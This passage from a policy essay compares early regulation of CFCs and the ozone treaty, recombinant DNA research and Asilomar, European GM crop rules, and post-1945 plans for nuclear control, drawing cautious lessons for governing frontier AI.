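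An earlier ozone scare began around 1970, when some scientists warned that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners would erode the layer. Congress ended the programme in 1971, though cost and noise also counted against it. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical magazine article, treats the episode as a false alarm because scientists later found no great danger. If it was one, it did little to discredit the next warning. The dispute also led the government to fund research on the stratosphere, which trained people who later studied CFCs.

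### The stall

The aerosol ban did not lead directly to wider controls, as it would have if early pressure had simply kept building. In October 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) outlined a plan to freeze CFC production. Producers and users of CFCs formed an alliance to fight the plan, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, did not pursue it. At about the same time, DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, cut back its research on substitutes. It had found candidates, but they would have cost several times as much to make, and without a rule customers had no reason to pay for them.

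The science had also become less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC use would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. Its estimate fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The falling estimates made waiting for better evidence look wise until 1985, when the evidence turned sharply the other way.

The aerosol ban may have contributed to the stall. It covered the use that people could see and easily give up, but left CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam, where a boycott was much harder. Willi and colleagues note that new uses and growth in existing ones offset the first aerosol bans.

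Early rules also made a treaty harder to agree. In 1980 the European Community capped its capacity to make the main CFCs and required a 30% cut in their use in aerosols. European factories had plenty of spare capacity, so the cap barely restricted their production. When treaty talks began, each side wanted the rest of the world to adopt a rule it already followed. The United States and its allies proposed a ban on CFCs in aerosols, and the Europeans proposed a cap on capacity. As a result, the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained promises of research and cooperation but no limits on CFCs.

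One early step survived the stall. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act had let the EPA regulate substances that could reasonably be expected to harm the stratosphere, without waiting for proof. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for failing to follow up its 1980 plan. In the settlement, the EPA agreed to decide on further CFC rules during 1987. American producers now faced possible national rules that would not apply to their European competitors, which gave them a reason to want a treaty. This is the clearest link between the early campaign and the later controls, and it depended on a clause in a statute while public interest was low.

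### Why the treaty could tighten

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over Antarctica had dropped by about 30%. No model had predicted it. The "ozone hole" drew attention to the problem, but negotiators agreed to leave it out of their case for controls because nobody had yet established its cause. Countries signed the protocol in September 1987 on the basis of a theory and model forecasts that still differed. Aircraft measurements firmly tying the hole to chlorine came out just afterwards.

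The original treaty was modest. Industrial countries would freeze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. They would also freeze consumption of halons, a group of bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. But the treaty gave governments several ways to go further.

The Montreal Protocol required its parties to review the controls at least every four years from 1990, using panels of experts. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) is the tenth major report from the scientific panel, and about 230 scientists from 30 countries helped prepare it. A separate panel reports on technology and costs, so governments learn how bad the damage is and which uses of ozone-depleting chemicals already have substitutes.

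Governments can then make an "adjustment", which speeds up the timetable for a chemical already on the list. They try to reach consensus, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment. It binds every member about six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members can also allow exemptions, as they did for CFCs in asthma inhalers.

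The protocol barred members from trading the listed chemicals with non-members, though some of the bans were phased in. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more suppliers and customers, which made joining more attractive. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund to pay for the switch away from these chemicals, with an initial $160 million for three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was unspent money carried over.

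The table shows the main dates they set. HCFCs are CFC substitutes that do much less damage to ozone, HFCs are later substitutes that contain no chlorine, and methyl bromide is a pesticide. Years refer to 1 January unless marked otherwise.

| Meeting | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | CFCs halved from mid-1998; halons frozen from 1992 | Same steps ten years later |
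| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons ended by 2000, the solvent methyl chloroform by 2005 | CFCs and halons ended by 2010, methyl chloroform by 2015 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons ended by 1994, CFCs and methyl chloroform by 1996, HCFCs by 2030 | London dates kept |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide ended by 2010 | HCFCs ended by 2040 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide ended by 2005 | Methyl bromide ended by 2015 |
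| Beijing, 1999 | HCFC production frozen from 2004 | HCFC production frozen from 2016 |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs ended by 2020, apart from a small servicing allowance | HCFCs ended by 2030, apart from a small servicing allowance |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs cut by 85% by 2036 | HFCs cut by 80 to 85% by 2045 or 2047 |

Some of the tightening followed an alarm that proved exaggerated. Early in 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic. The US Senate voted 96 to 0 for faster action, and the government moved its CFC deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995, as Reason recounts. No Arctic hole opened that spring. That November, the Copenhagen meeting adopted nearly the same deadline for all industrial countries, and there has been little reason to regret it since.

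The treaty also contained mistakes of the kind that critics of early rules predict. It encouraged industry to switch to HCFCs and then HFCs, many of which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to cut HFCs until 2016. NOAA estimates that the cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Another mistake, still in place, was the 1987 text's exemption for chemicals that factories use as feedstocks (ingredients for other products), which assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that the leaks are much larger. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) gives their figure as about 3.6%, and reports that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions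 by about seven years. The adjustment procedure made mistakes easier to correct, but somebody still had to notice them and want to fix them.

### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making any CFCs that reputable evidence showed were endangering health by depleting the ozone layer. For a decade it argued that the evidence was insufficient. In September 1986 it announced support for an international limit on CFC emissions and revived its work on substitutes. Early in 1988 three US senators asked the company to keep its promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere as well. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

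Historians disagree about DuPont's reasons. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company saw a commercial advantage. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in only about 2% of its revenue, while the substitutes would sell at higher prices and favour firms with large research budgets. A worldwide rule would create a market for the substitutes and hold European rivals to the same terms. Edward Parson, in his 2003 history of the treaty, doubts the common suspicion that DuPont already had substitutes ready, and gives more weight to the science and the threat of American regulation.

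Parson's account fits the timing in 1988 better, since DuPont would hardly have rejected a ban three weeks before announcing its own if it had been carrying out a settled plan to profit from one. Maxwell and Briscoe's account is stronger for 1986, when DuPont wanted limits that would also bind its competitors. On both accounts, the prospect of regulation was essential because without it there was no market for the more expensive substitutes.

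### What would have happened otherwise

In 2009 a NASA team led by Paul Newman simulated a "world avoided", in which nobody regulated CFCs and production grew by 3% a year. That world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. According to NASA Earth Observatory, ozone over the tropics falls to near zero within six years in the 2050s. The summer noon UV index in the middle latitudes reaches 30, three times the level now considered extreme.

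These numbers show how dangerous CFCs were, but they overstate what the treaty achieved, because governments would surely have acted before 2065. A more useful comparison comes from a 1996 study by Harry Slaper and colleagues, which modelled skin cancer in the United States and north-west Europe under different versions of the rules. Incidence quadrupled by 2100 with no controls and doubled under the original 1987 terms. Under the Copenhagen terms, the increase peaked at about 10% around 2060. Most of the protection therefore came from the tightening, and the 1987 treaty would have been a failure if governments had stopped there.

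None of these studies estimates the harm from a ten-year delay. The atmospheric scientist John Daniel told Discover's *unintended consequences* that there was "absolutely no telling" what it would have done. As a rough estimate, an industry growing 3% a year would have been a third larger when cuts began. CFC-12, one of the two main CFCs, has an atmospheric lifetime of 102 years, so about 68% of any that escaped in 1987 is still in the air in 2026. In the terms of the earlier worked example, delay made a large share of the harm unavoidable.

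Daniel also worked with Willi and others on a study of the opposite case, in which the world acted in 1975 with chemicals and methods that were already available or could soon have been. They assume a 97% cut in the main aerosol uses, along with better servicing of cooling equipment. They conclude that the ozone hole would have been smaller and recovery would have come sooner. But they don't blame the governments of the time, since the science was disputed and nobody had a credible estimate of the costs.

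NOAA's 2022 assessment, the latest full one, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 across most of the world, 2045 in the Arctic and 2066 in the Antarctic. The full version of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of the year. Single years are a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, while the Ozone Secretariat ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest since 1979. The Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to unusually strong polar winds and considers the recovery still on track.

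### How far the case transfers

CFCs were unusually easy to govern. Only five companies made them in the United States, and DuPont made about half of the total. This concentration carries over best to frontier AI, which only a few companies can build.

The ozone case is harder to compare with AI when it comes to substitutes. People who bought a refrigerator wanted cold food and didn't care which gas produced it. Willi and colleagues say the change cost so little that few consumers noticed. Customers of AI companies pay for the capability itself, which in some cases is also what makes a model dangerous. A country that gave up CFCs also lost no military or scientific advantage to one that kept them.

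The ozone case suggests, though, that regulators need not wait until every substitute exists. Hydrocarbon propellants were already available for aerosols in 1975, but other replacements came quickly once companies expected a treaty. Willi and colleagues describe how, in January 1988, after a year of research, AT&T and Bell Laboratories announced a cleaning fluid that could replace half the use of one CFC. That May, American food packagers agreed to stop using another CFC within a year. The decision to regulate therefore produced much of what made the treaty affordable. AI rules could similarly speed the development of safety methods if firms can meet the rules through engineering. They would do less where nobody knows what a solution would look like.

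The largest difference between regulating CFCs and regulating AI is measurement. Scientists can use air samples to determine how much CFC the world is releasing, whatever governments report. When emissions of CFC-11 turned out to be higher than official figures could explain, scientists traced at least half of the excess to one region, and emissions then fell substantially, according to NOAA. AI regulators have no equivalent measurement and depend heavily on what developers disclose. Even the ozone treaty's monitoring has gaps, and at the November 2026 meeting governments could not agree on how to run additional stations.

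Luck with the evidence also helped strengthen the treaty. News of the hole came about a year after official estimates of ozone loss had reached their lowest point. The hole was dramatic and visible on a satellite map, but still far from catastrophic for most people. Rowland told Ochert (1999), in *A warm weather warning*, that he feared governments would need another environmental crisis before they acted again. Without such an early sign of danger, the 1987 treaty could have stayed at its original strength.

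## Genetic engineering: safety rules relaxed in the laboratory, crops blocked in Europe

The ozone treaty began weak, and governments tightened it as the evidence of damage grew. Genetic engineering is the opposite case. The accidents scientists feared in the 1970s did not happen, so the question is whether rules written before people understood the danger could be loosened. American officials relaxed their laboratory rules within a few years, but most of the restrictions European governments placed on genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s are still in force.

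### A voluntary pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned Berg that this might be dangerous, and Berg, though annoyed, shelved the experiment. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that worked with DNA from any two organisms, so many other laboratories could soon do experiments like the one Berg had shelved.

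Scientists who heard Boyer's talk voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy set up a committee, chaired by Berg, which published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they knew more. The letter also proposed an international conference and a permanent advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone appears to have kept to it. The pause covered only three types of experiment, partly because the organisers thought other scientists would reject a longer list.

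The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast, with about 150 people from 15 countries. It recommended that most experiments go ahead, with precautions matched to the risk. The NIH committee held its first meeting the next day and spent most of the year turning the recommendations into detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued in June 1976.

According to the NIH official Bernard Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the guidelines banned some experiments and set two kinds of containment for the rest. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. At P3, air flowed inward through the whole laboratory to keep microbes from drifting out. Biological containment meant using microbes that would struggle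 to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used a harmless laboratory strain called *E. coli* K-12. For EK2 and EK3, scientists weakened the strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and had to submit survival data to the NIH.

Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, issued the guidelines first and finished the environmental impact statement afterwards, although federal law arguably required the opposite order. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he gives one reason for not waiting. The statement could have taken years, but by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were losing their influence over scientists, and some cities were threatening to write their own rules.

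### Cambridge and Congress

The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they funded, but companies remained free to ignore them.

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a special recombinant DNA laboratory. Two weeks later it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and it later extended the moratorium by three months. The council also appointed a review board of seven residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and, as Cambridge Day describes it, worked like a jury.

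The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards, and in February 1977 the council agreed unanimously. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that even the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for the ordinance.

This small early step made a later one easier. When the biotechnology company Biogen announced plans for a Cambridge plant in 1980, the city revived the board to consider rules for manufacturing, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Committee Will Study Manufacture* (1980). The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for a standing biosafety committee. Cambridge became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology with the ordinance in place, so the ordinance did not drive the industry away.

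In Washington, early action had almost the opposite effect. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to extend the guidelines to everyone (Talbot counts 16, Fredrickson 12). According to Fredrickson, the proposed penalties alarmed scientists, who lobbied hard against them. None of the bills reached the floor of either house. Berg later told Grace that politicians lost interest in restrictions once they saw the commercial prospects. Meanwhile, most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*), which made a law look less necessary.

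Many of the scientists at Asilomar had wanted this outcome. Grace reports that both participants and critics considered avoiding outside regulation a large motive for the conference. The early voluntary rules therefore probably made a binding law less likely. The lack of a law did little harm because the research proved safe, but no one could have counted on that in 1977.

### Why the laboratory rules could loosen

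Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revising within six months. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn *E. coli* K-12 into a dangerous germ. But the revised guidelines did not take effect until January 1979.

Since the guidelines were not a statute, the NIH could change them without asking Congress. But the first version promised frequent revision without setting out a procedure for it. Opponents of the research could therefore challenge how each change was made, and the government responded with more hearings, comment periods and environmental reviews. In May 1977 Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant research. A second lawsuit tried to block an experiment designed to measure the risk, but in March 1978 a court refused to stop it. Fredrickson wrote that the guidelines were "practically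 frozen" for two and a half years.

The 1978 revision lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. It also added a procedure for changing the guidelines, which the earlier version lacked. Anyone could propose a change, and the NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting. The committee debated it in public and voted, and a federal official then decided. Over the next few years the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. It also enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

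The NIH also paid for experiments on the risks, and the results gave the committee grounds to relax particular rules. Talbot reported that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without anyone demonstrating a hazard. The guidelines still exist, but the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists most routine cloning in *E. coli* K-12 as exempt.

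This is good evidence for writing rules that officials can reverse, provided the rules also specify how to do so. It is weaker evidence that officials would have tightened the rules if evidence of harm had emerged. The people who wanted looser rules were eminent scientists with easy access to the NIH, and each uneventful year helped their case. Grace thinks the committee could have moved individual experiments into stricter categories, but doubts that scientists would have agreed to shut down a large part of their field on suspicion of danger alone.

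### What Asilomar achieved

Katja Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can foresee a danger and prevent it, and according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the institute wanted to know whether the story was true. Grace worked from published histories and four interviews, two of them with the conference organisers Berg and David Baltimore.

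She found that the organisers got nearly everything they asked for, including the pause, the guidelines and the committee. But they did not avert the dangers they feared, because those dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this in 1975. The clearest benefit was better laboratory safety in general, because the field was attracting newcomers who had never learned to handle microbes and the guidelines forced them to learn.

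Grace also asked whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism would escape about once a month without precautions, and the precautions halve that chance. They would halve the harm from an organism that causes brief stomach aches, but if the organism would destroy civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed.

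The historian Sheldon Krimsky criticised the conference for framing the question narrowly. The organisers kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda and concentrated on the experiments that participants wanted to do. Commercial uses got little attention. A number of journalists attended, but few other outsiders did. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one participant recalls being one of only four non-scientists who took part. When one working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organisers declined to publish its view at length beside their own. Krimsky suspects they feared that visible disagreement would encourage others to take control.

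Berg and Baltimore reply that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They think the same approach would fail on a subject such as stem cells, where people disagree about values. Their explanation is plausible and compatible with Krimsky's account, since a narrow agenda made agreement easier and also left the decision with people who stood to gain from continuing the research.

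Keeping the membership narrow helped make the first guidelines too strict, even by the scientists' own standards. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted more experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to start an epidemic.

Grace had hoped to learn whether people can prepare for a danger many years ahead, as AI safety researchers were then trying to do. Asilomar turned out to be a poor test because the risky experiments were already possible, and she found no sign that anyone there was preparing for risks more than 15 years away.

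### Europe turns against modified crops

Activists in Europe had questioned the safety of genetic engineering since the 1980s, but had little effect until 1996. In March that year the first GM crops arrived and the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. In February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023), a study of the protests that followed, treats all three events as triggers, although neither the cattle disease nor the cloned sheep had any logical connection with the safety of GM food. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

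The campaigners were few but inventive. Some occupied the offices of the seed company Monsanto dressed as superheroes, and others blocked ships or tore up experimental fields. Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets with leaflets and publicity. The British chain Iceland gave up GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large European chains and food manufacturers had followed by spring 1999. Shoppers had little reason to object to the removal of GM ingredients, because the crops mainly helped farmers and made food only slightly cheaper.

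Several governments had already banned crops that the European Union had approved. EU approvals of new GM crops stopped in 1998, and in June 1999 five governments made the halt explicit by refusing to approve any more. The halt lasted until 2004.

Harrison attributes much of the campaigners' success to how Europe made decisions. National governments could set their own rules, and Green parties were in office in several countries. Companies found the differing rules awkward and began to favour a single European standard. But strict countries could block any standard they thought too weak, so the common rules moved towards theirs. Companies also gave up on research in Europe, partly because activists kept destroying it. Field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, which left fewer European firms and farmers with a reason to defend the technology.

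Approvals resumed under new laws from 2001 and 2003, which require a long risk assessment for each crop. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) puts the cost of developing a product under these rules at several tens of millions of euros, which only large multinationals can afford. The rules therefore favour companies like Monsanto, which was the main target of the movement against GM crops. The EU later let national governments refuse a crop on grounds other than safety, even after the EU's own experts had judged it safe. In 2018, according to Harrison, Europe grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops and the United States more than 70 million.

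### Gene editing and the law of 2026

In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 GM law also covers gene-edited crops, although legislators wrote it before the gene-editing tool CRISPR existed. CRISPR, which scientists described in 2012, can make small changes at a chosen point in a plant's DNA. Ordinary tests usually cannot distinguish these changes from natural mutations. The Genetic Literacy Project's opinion piece *Viewpoint* criticizes the judges for treating a precise tool as the equivalent of much cruder ones.

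In 2023 the European Commission proposed separate rules for plants produced with "new genomic techniques" (NGTs), and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. The rules sort these plants into two categories. The first is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the law treats them like conventional plants. The second is for plants with larger or more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides be excluded from the first category. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026) reports that governments may still ban cultivation of plants in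 the second category, and that organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

The new rules apply from 17 July 2028, and the European Commission says edited plants remain under the old ones until then. The change will take effect 27 years after the 2001 law and 16 years after scientists described CRISPR. The NIH took two and a half years to make its first revision and about three months for each later one. An NIH official could decide after a committee vote, but a European change needed a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and a large majority of governments.

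The delay also gave organic farmers and GM-free food businesses a commercial reason to defend the old rules, because they have built their trade on keeping modified plants out. The same kind of policy feedback protected American pensions. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that the EU's courts published two challenges to the new law in September 2026, one from Slovakia and one from a group that includes German organic plant breeders. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an organic farmers' association, wants Austria to join Slovakia's case. The reform does nothing for older kinds of GM crop, and according to GMWatch's *Review 606*, the industry has not managed to roll back the restrictions on them.

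### Prudence or costly error?

Critics of the European rules say they cause heavy losses to prevent a harm that has not appeared in decades of use elsewhere. The losses are mostly invisible because they are crops nobody bred and small companies nobody founded. Estimates of the total are unreliable. The Genetic Literacy Project, which favours biotechnology, publicised a report called *The €3 Trillion Cost of Saying No*, but a figure that large depends on guesses about what a whole future industry would have produced.

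Defenders of Europe's restrictions argue from precaution that a modified plant that spreads in the wild may be impossible to recall, and that an organic farmer whose fields it contaminates can lose a livelihood even if the food is safe. They also argue that people should be free to refuse a food without proving it harmful. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* adds that Europe has so few GM crops because consumers and the market rejected them. If so, the law is responsible for only part of the gap with the United States and of the cost.

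The case for caution was much stronger in 1999 than it is now. GM crops had been planted commercially for only a few years, European shoppers gave up very little by waiting, and evidence could accumulate in the Americas at no risk to Europe. It did, but Europe hardly changed its rules for older GM crops in response. Europe also kept importing large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, which is hard to reconcile with a serious fear for health. Consumer choice is a good reason to require labels, but a weaker reason for an approval process that small breeders cannot afford. The initial halt was therefore defensible, but keeping nearly the same rules for a quarter of a century looks like an error.

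### A model for pausing AI?

Harrison studied these protests to find out whether similar ones could bring about a US-led pause in AI development within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops, surveyed six expert historians, and then spent another ten hours on research about social movements. He discloses that he has taken part in AI protests.

Harrison was hopeful because polls already showed public support for a pause, and the GM campaign had succeeded without mass demonstrations and against a rich industry. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, and biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Harrison doubted that AI companies were spending at that rate in 2023, though he expected this to change. The main obstacle was that AI protesters had no equivalent of the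 Green parties in government. He concluded that a pause was possible but would be hard to achieve in the short run.

Harrison's history gives some support to the claim that early leverage compounds. Activist groups had worked on the issue for about a decade with little success, but they were ready to use the scares of 1996 and 1997 when they came. He therefore advises AI campaigners to build organisations before a trigger event arrives. However, we can't tell from this history how much the groundwork added, because mad cow disease might have turned Europeans against unfamiliar food anyway.

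Harrison chose GM crops because, like AI, they were a new and profitable technology that powerful companies were pushing, and because no disaster had shown them to be dangerous. But he points out that GM crops had little military importance and that European countries could restrict them without a treaty. Supermarkets feared losing customers, whereas AI developers were already accepting large losses to build better models, so a boycott would worry them less. The study's main limit is that it examines a single successful campaign, so it can't show how often similar campaigns fail. Harrison's companion piece, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), looks at more technologies but gives each only two to four hours of research.

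Harrison deliberately did not assess whether the GM restrictions were wise. When a reader objected that most plant scientists consider them a mistake, he agreed that Europe had over-regulated. The campaign against GM crops succeeded because of unrelated scares, hostile press coverage and anger at Monsanto, all of which would have worked just as well whether or not the crops were dangerous. Harrison recommends that AI protesters talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, because anger, unlike estimates of risk, moves people. That may well be right tactically, but a campaign run that way gives legislators little help in deciding which AI systems to restrict or when to lift the restrictions.

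## Nuclear weapons: early control failed, partial control came later

The danger that scientists feared at Asilomar turned out to be almost non-existent, but the danger of nuclear weapons was clear after August 1945. For the next sixteen months, governments discussed placing the new technology under international control before an arms race began. The talks failed, and by 1986 the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads. It now has about 12,187. This history raises the separate questions of whether governments wasted a real chance in 1946 and how much later generations could still recover.

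### Four plans for controlling the bomb

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists on the American bomb project sent the government a secret warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that an arms race would start as soon as the United States revealed the weapon. It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American military planners, by contrast, had assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

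Franck and colleagues wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any agreement needed. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and his advisers were not persuaded, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). To control nuclear weapons, Franck and colleagues suggested rationing uranium ore. Agents of an international board would live at the mines and make sure no country got enough to produce bomb material on a large scale. That would have ruled out nuclear power too, so they also described a looser system that allowed unlimited production but tracked every pound of uranium.

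The State Department went further in March 1946 with the Acheson–Lilienthal report, most of which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote. The report started from the premise that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors "would not always know what to look for", as The Spectator (1946) put it that June. It therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any national mine would be an obvious violation. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no single country would hold most of them if the system collapsed.

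President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto, and left mining and refining to private companies. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko presented a rival plan that began with disarmament.

| Plan | What it would control | Who would check | When the US would give up its bombs |
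|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Uranium ore, rationed by country | Resident agents of an international board | Not specified |
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | All mines, refineries and dangerous plants, under international ownership | The authority's own staff | In stages, with no date |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Dangerous plants; mines and refineries under licence | The authority, backed by punishments without a veto | In stages, after controls were working |
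| Gromyko, June 1946 | The making and use of atomic weapons, under a general ban | A committee under the Security Council, with the veto | Within three months |

The American plans contained technical mistakes of the kind sceptics expect in early rules. Acheson and Lilienthal's experts thought the authority could hand out "denatured" nuclear fuel that would be useless for weapons, which isn't technically possible. They also thought uranium was scarce. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much uranium that controlling the mines was no longer workable. An authority founded in 1946 would have had to redesign itself within about ten years.

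### Could the Soviet Union have agreed?

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by disclosing its uranium resources while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the state of their research and the extent of their ore, and that his own government wanted them to reveal both before it decided whether to continue. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN authority. Americans had reasons to hold back too, because they were bringing their troops home from Europe while the Soviet army was still there, and the bomb seemed to make up for the imbalance.

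Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. His cables from late 1946, which David Holloway introduces in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. Holloway doubts that Stalin therefore wanted a deal, since a reasonable-looking alternative also helped to discredit Baruch's plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still could not pass the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

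Most historians who have worked on both governments think agreement was out of reach. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined". Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival, and better diplomacy would not have changed that. They can imagine success only if history had gone very differently, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko reach a similar conclusion in their history of the bomb and the Cold War. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, they argue that the bomb made partial cooperation useless and that no two countries were less ready for total cooperation than the United States and the Soviet Union.

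James Chace disagreed, arguing in his 1996 essay *Sharing the Atom Bomb* that the two powers might well have reached an agreement if Truman had followed Stimson, who after Hiroshima came to favor approaching Moscow directly. Oppenheimer also blamed his government for relying on UN forums instead of talking to Soviet leaders. A direct approach would have been better diplomacy, and Baruch's changes made it easier for Moscow to refuse. But Chace's argument assumes that Stalin was willing to stop building a bomb, and the Soviet documents released so far do not show that he was.

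If that is right, 1946 looked like a critical juncture but offered much less choice than that suggests. The episode is therefore poor evidence that delay wastes good opportunities, because acting earlier would have required a willing partner as well as a good plan. It does show how quickly a solution can become harder to achieve. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American arsenal at only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000.

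### Fallout and the test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died that September, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against the bomb. Fallout gave people far from any battlefield a personal reason to object. In St Louis, volunteers collected children's milk teeth so that scientists could measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that settles in bone. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered signatures from more than 9,000 scientists for a test ban, and in November 1961 perhaps 50,000 women protested in American cities with a new group, Women Strike for Peace.

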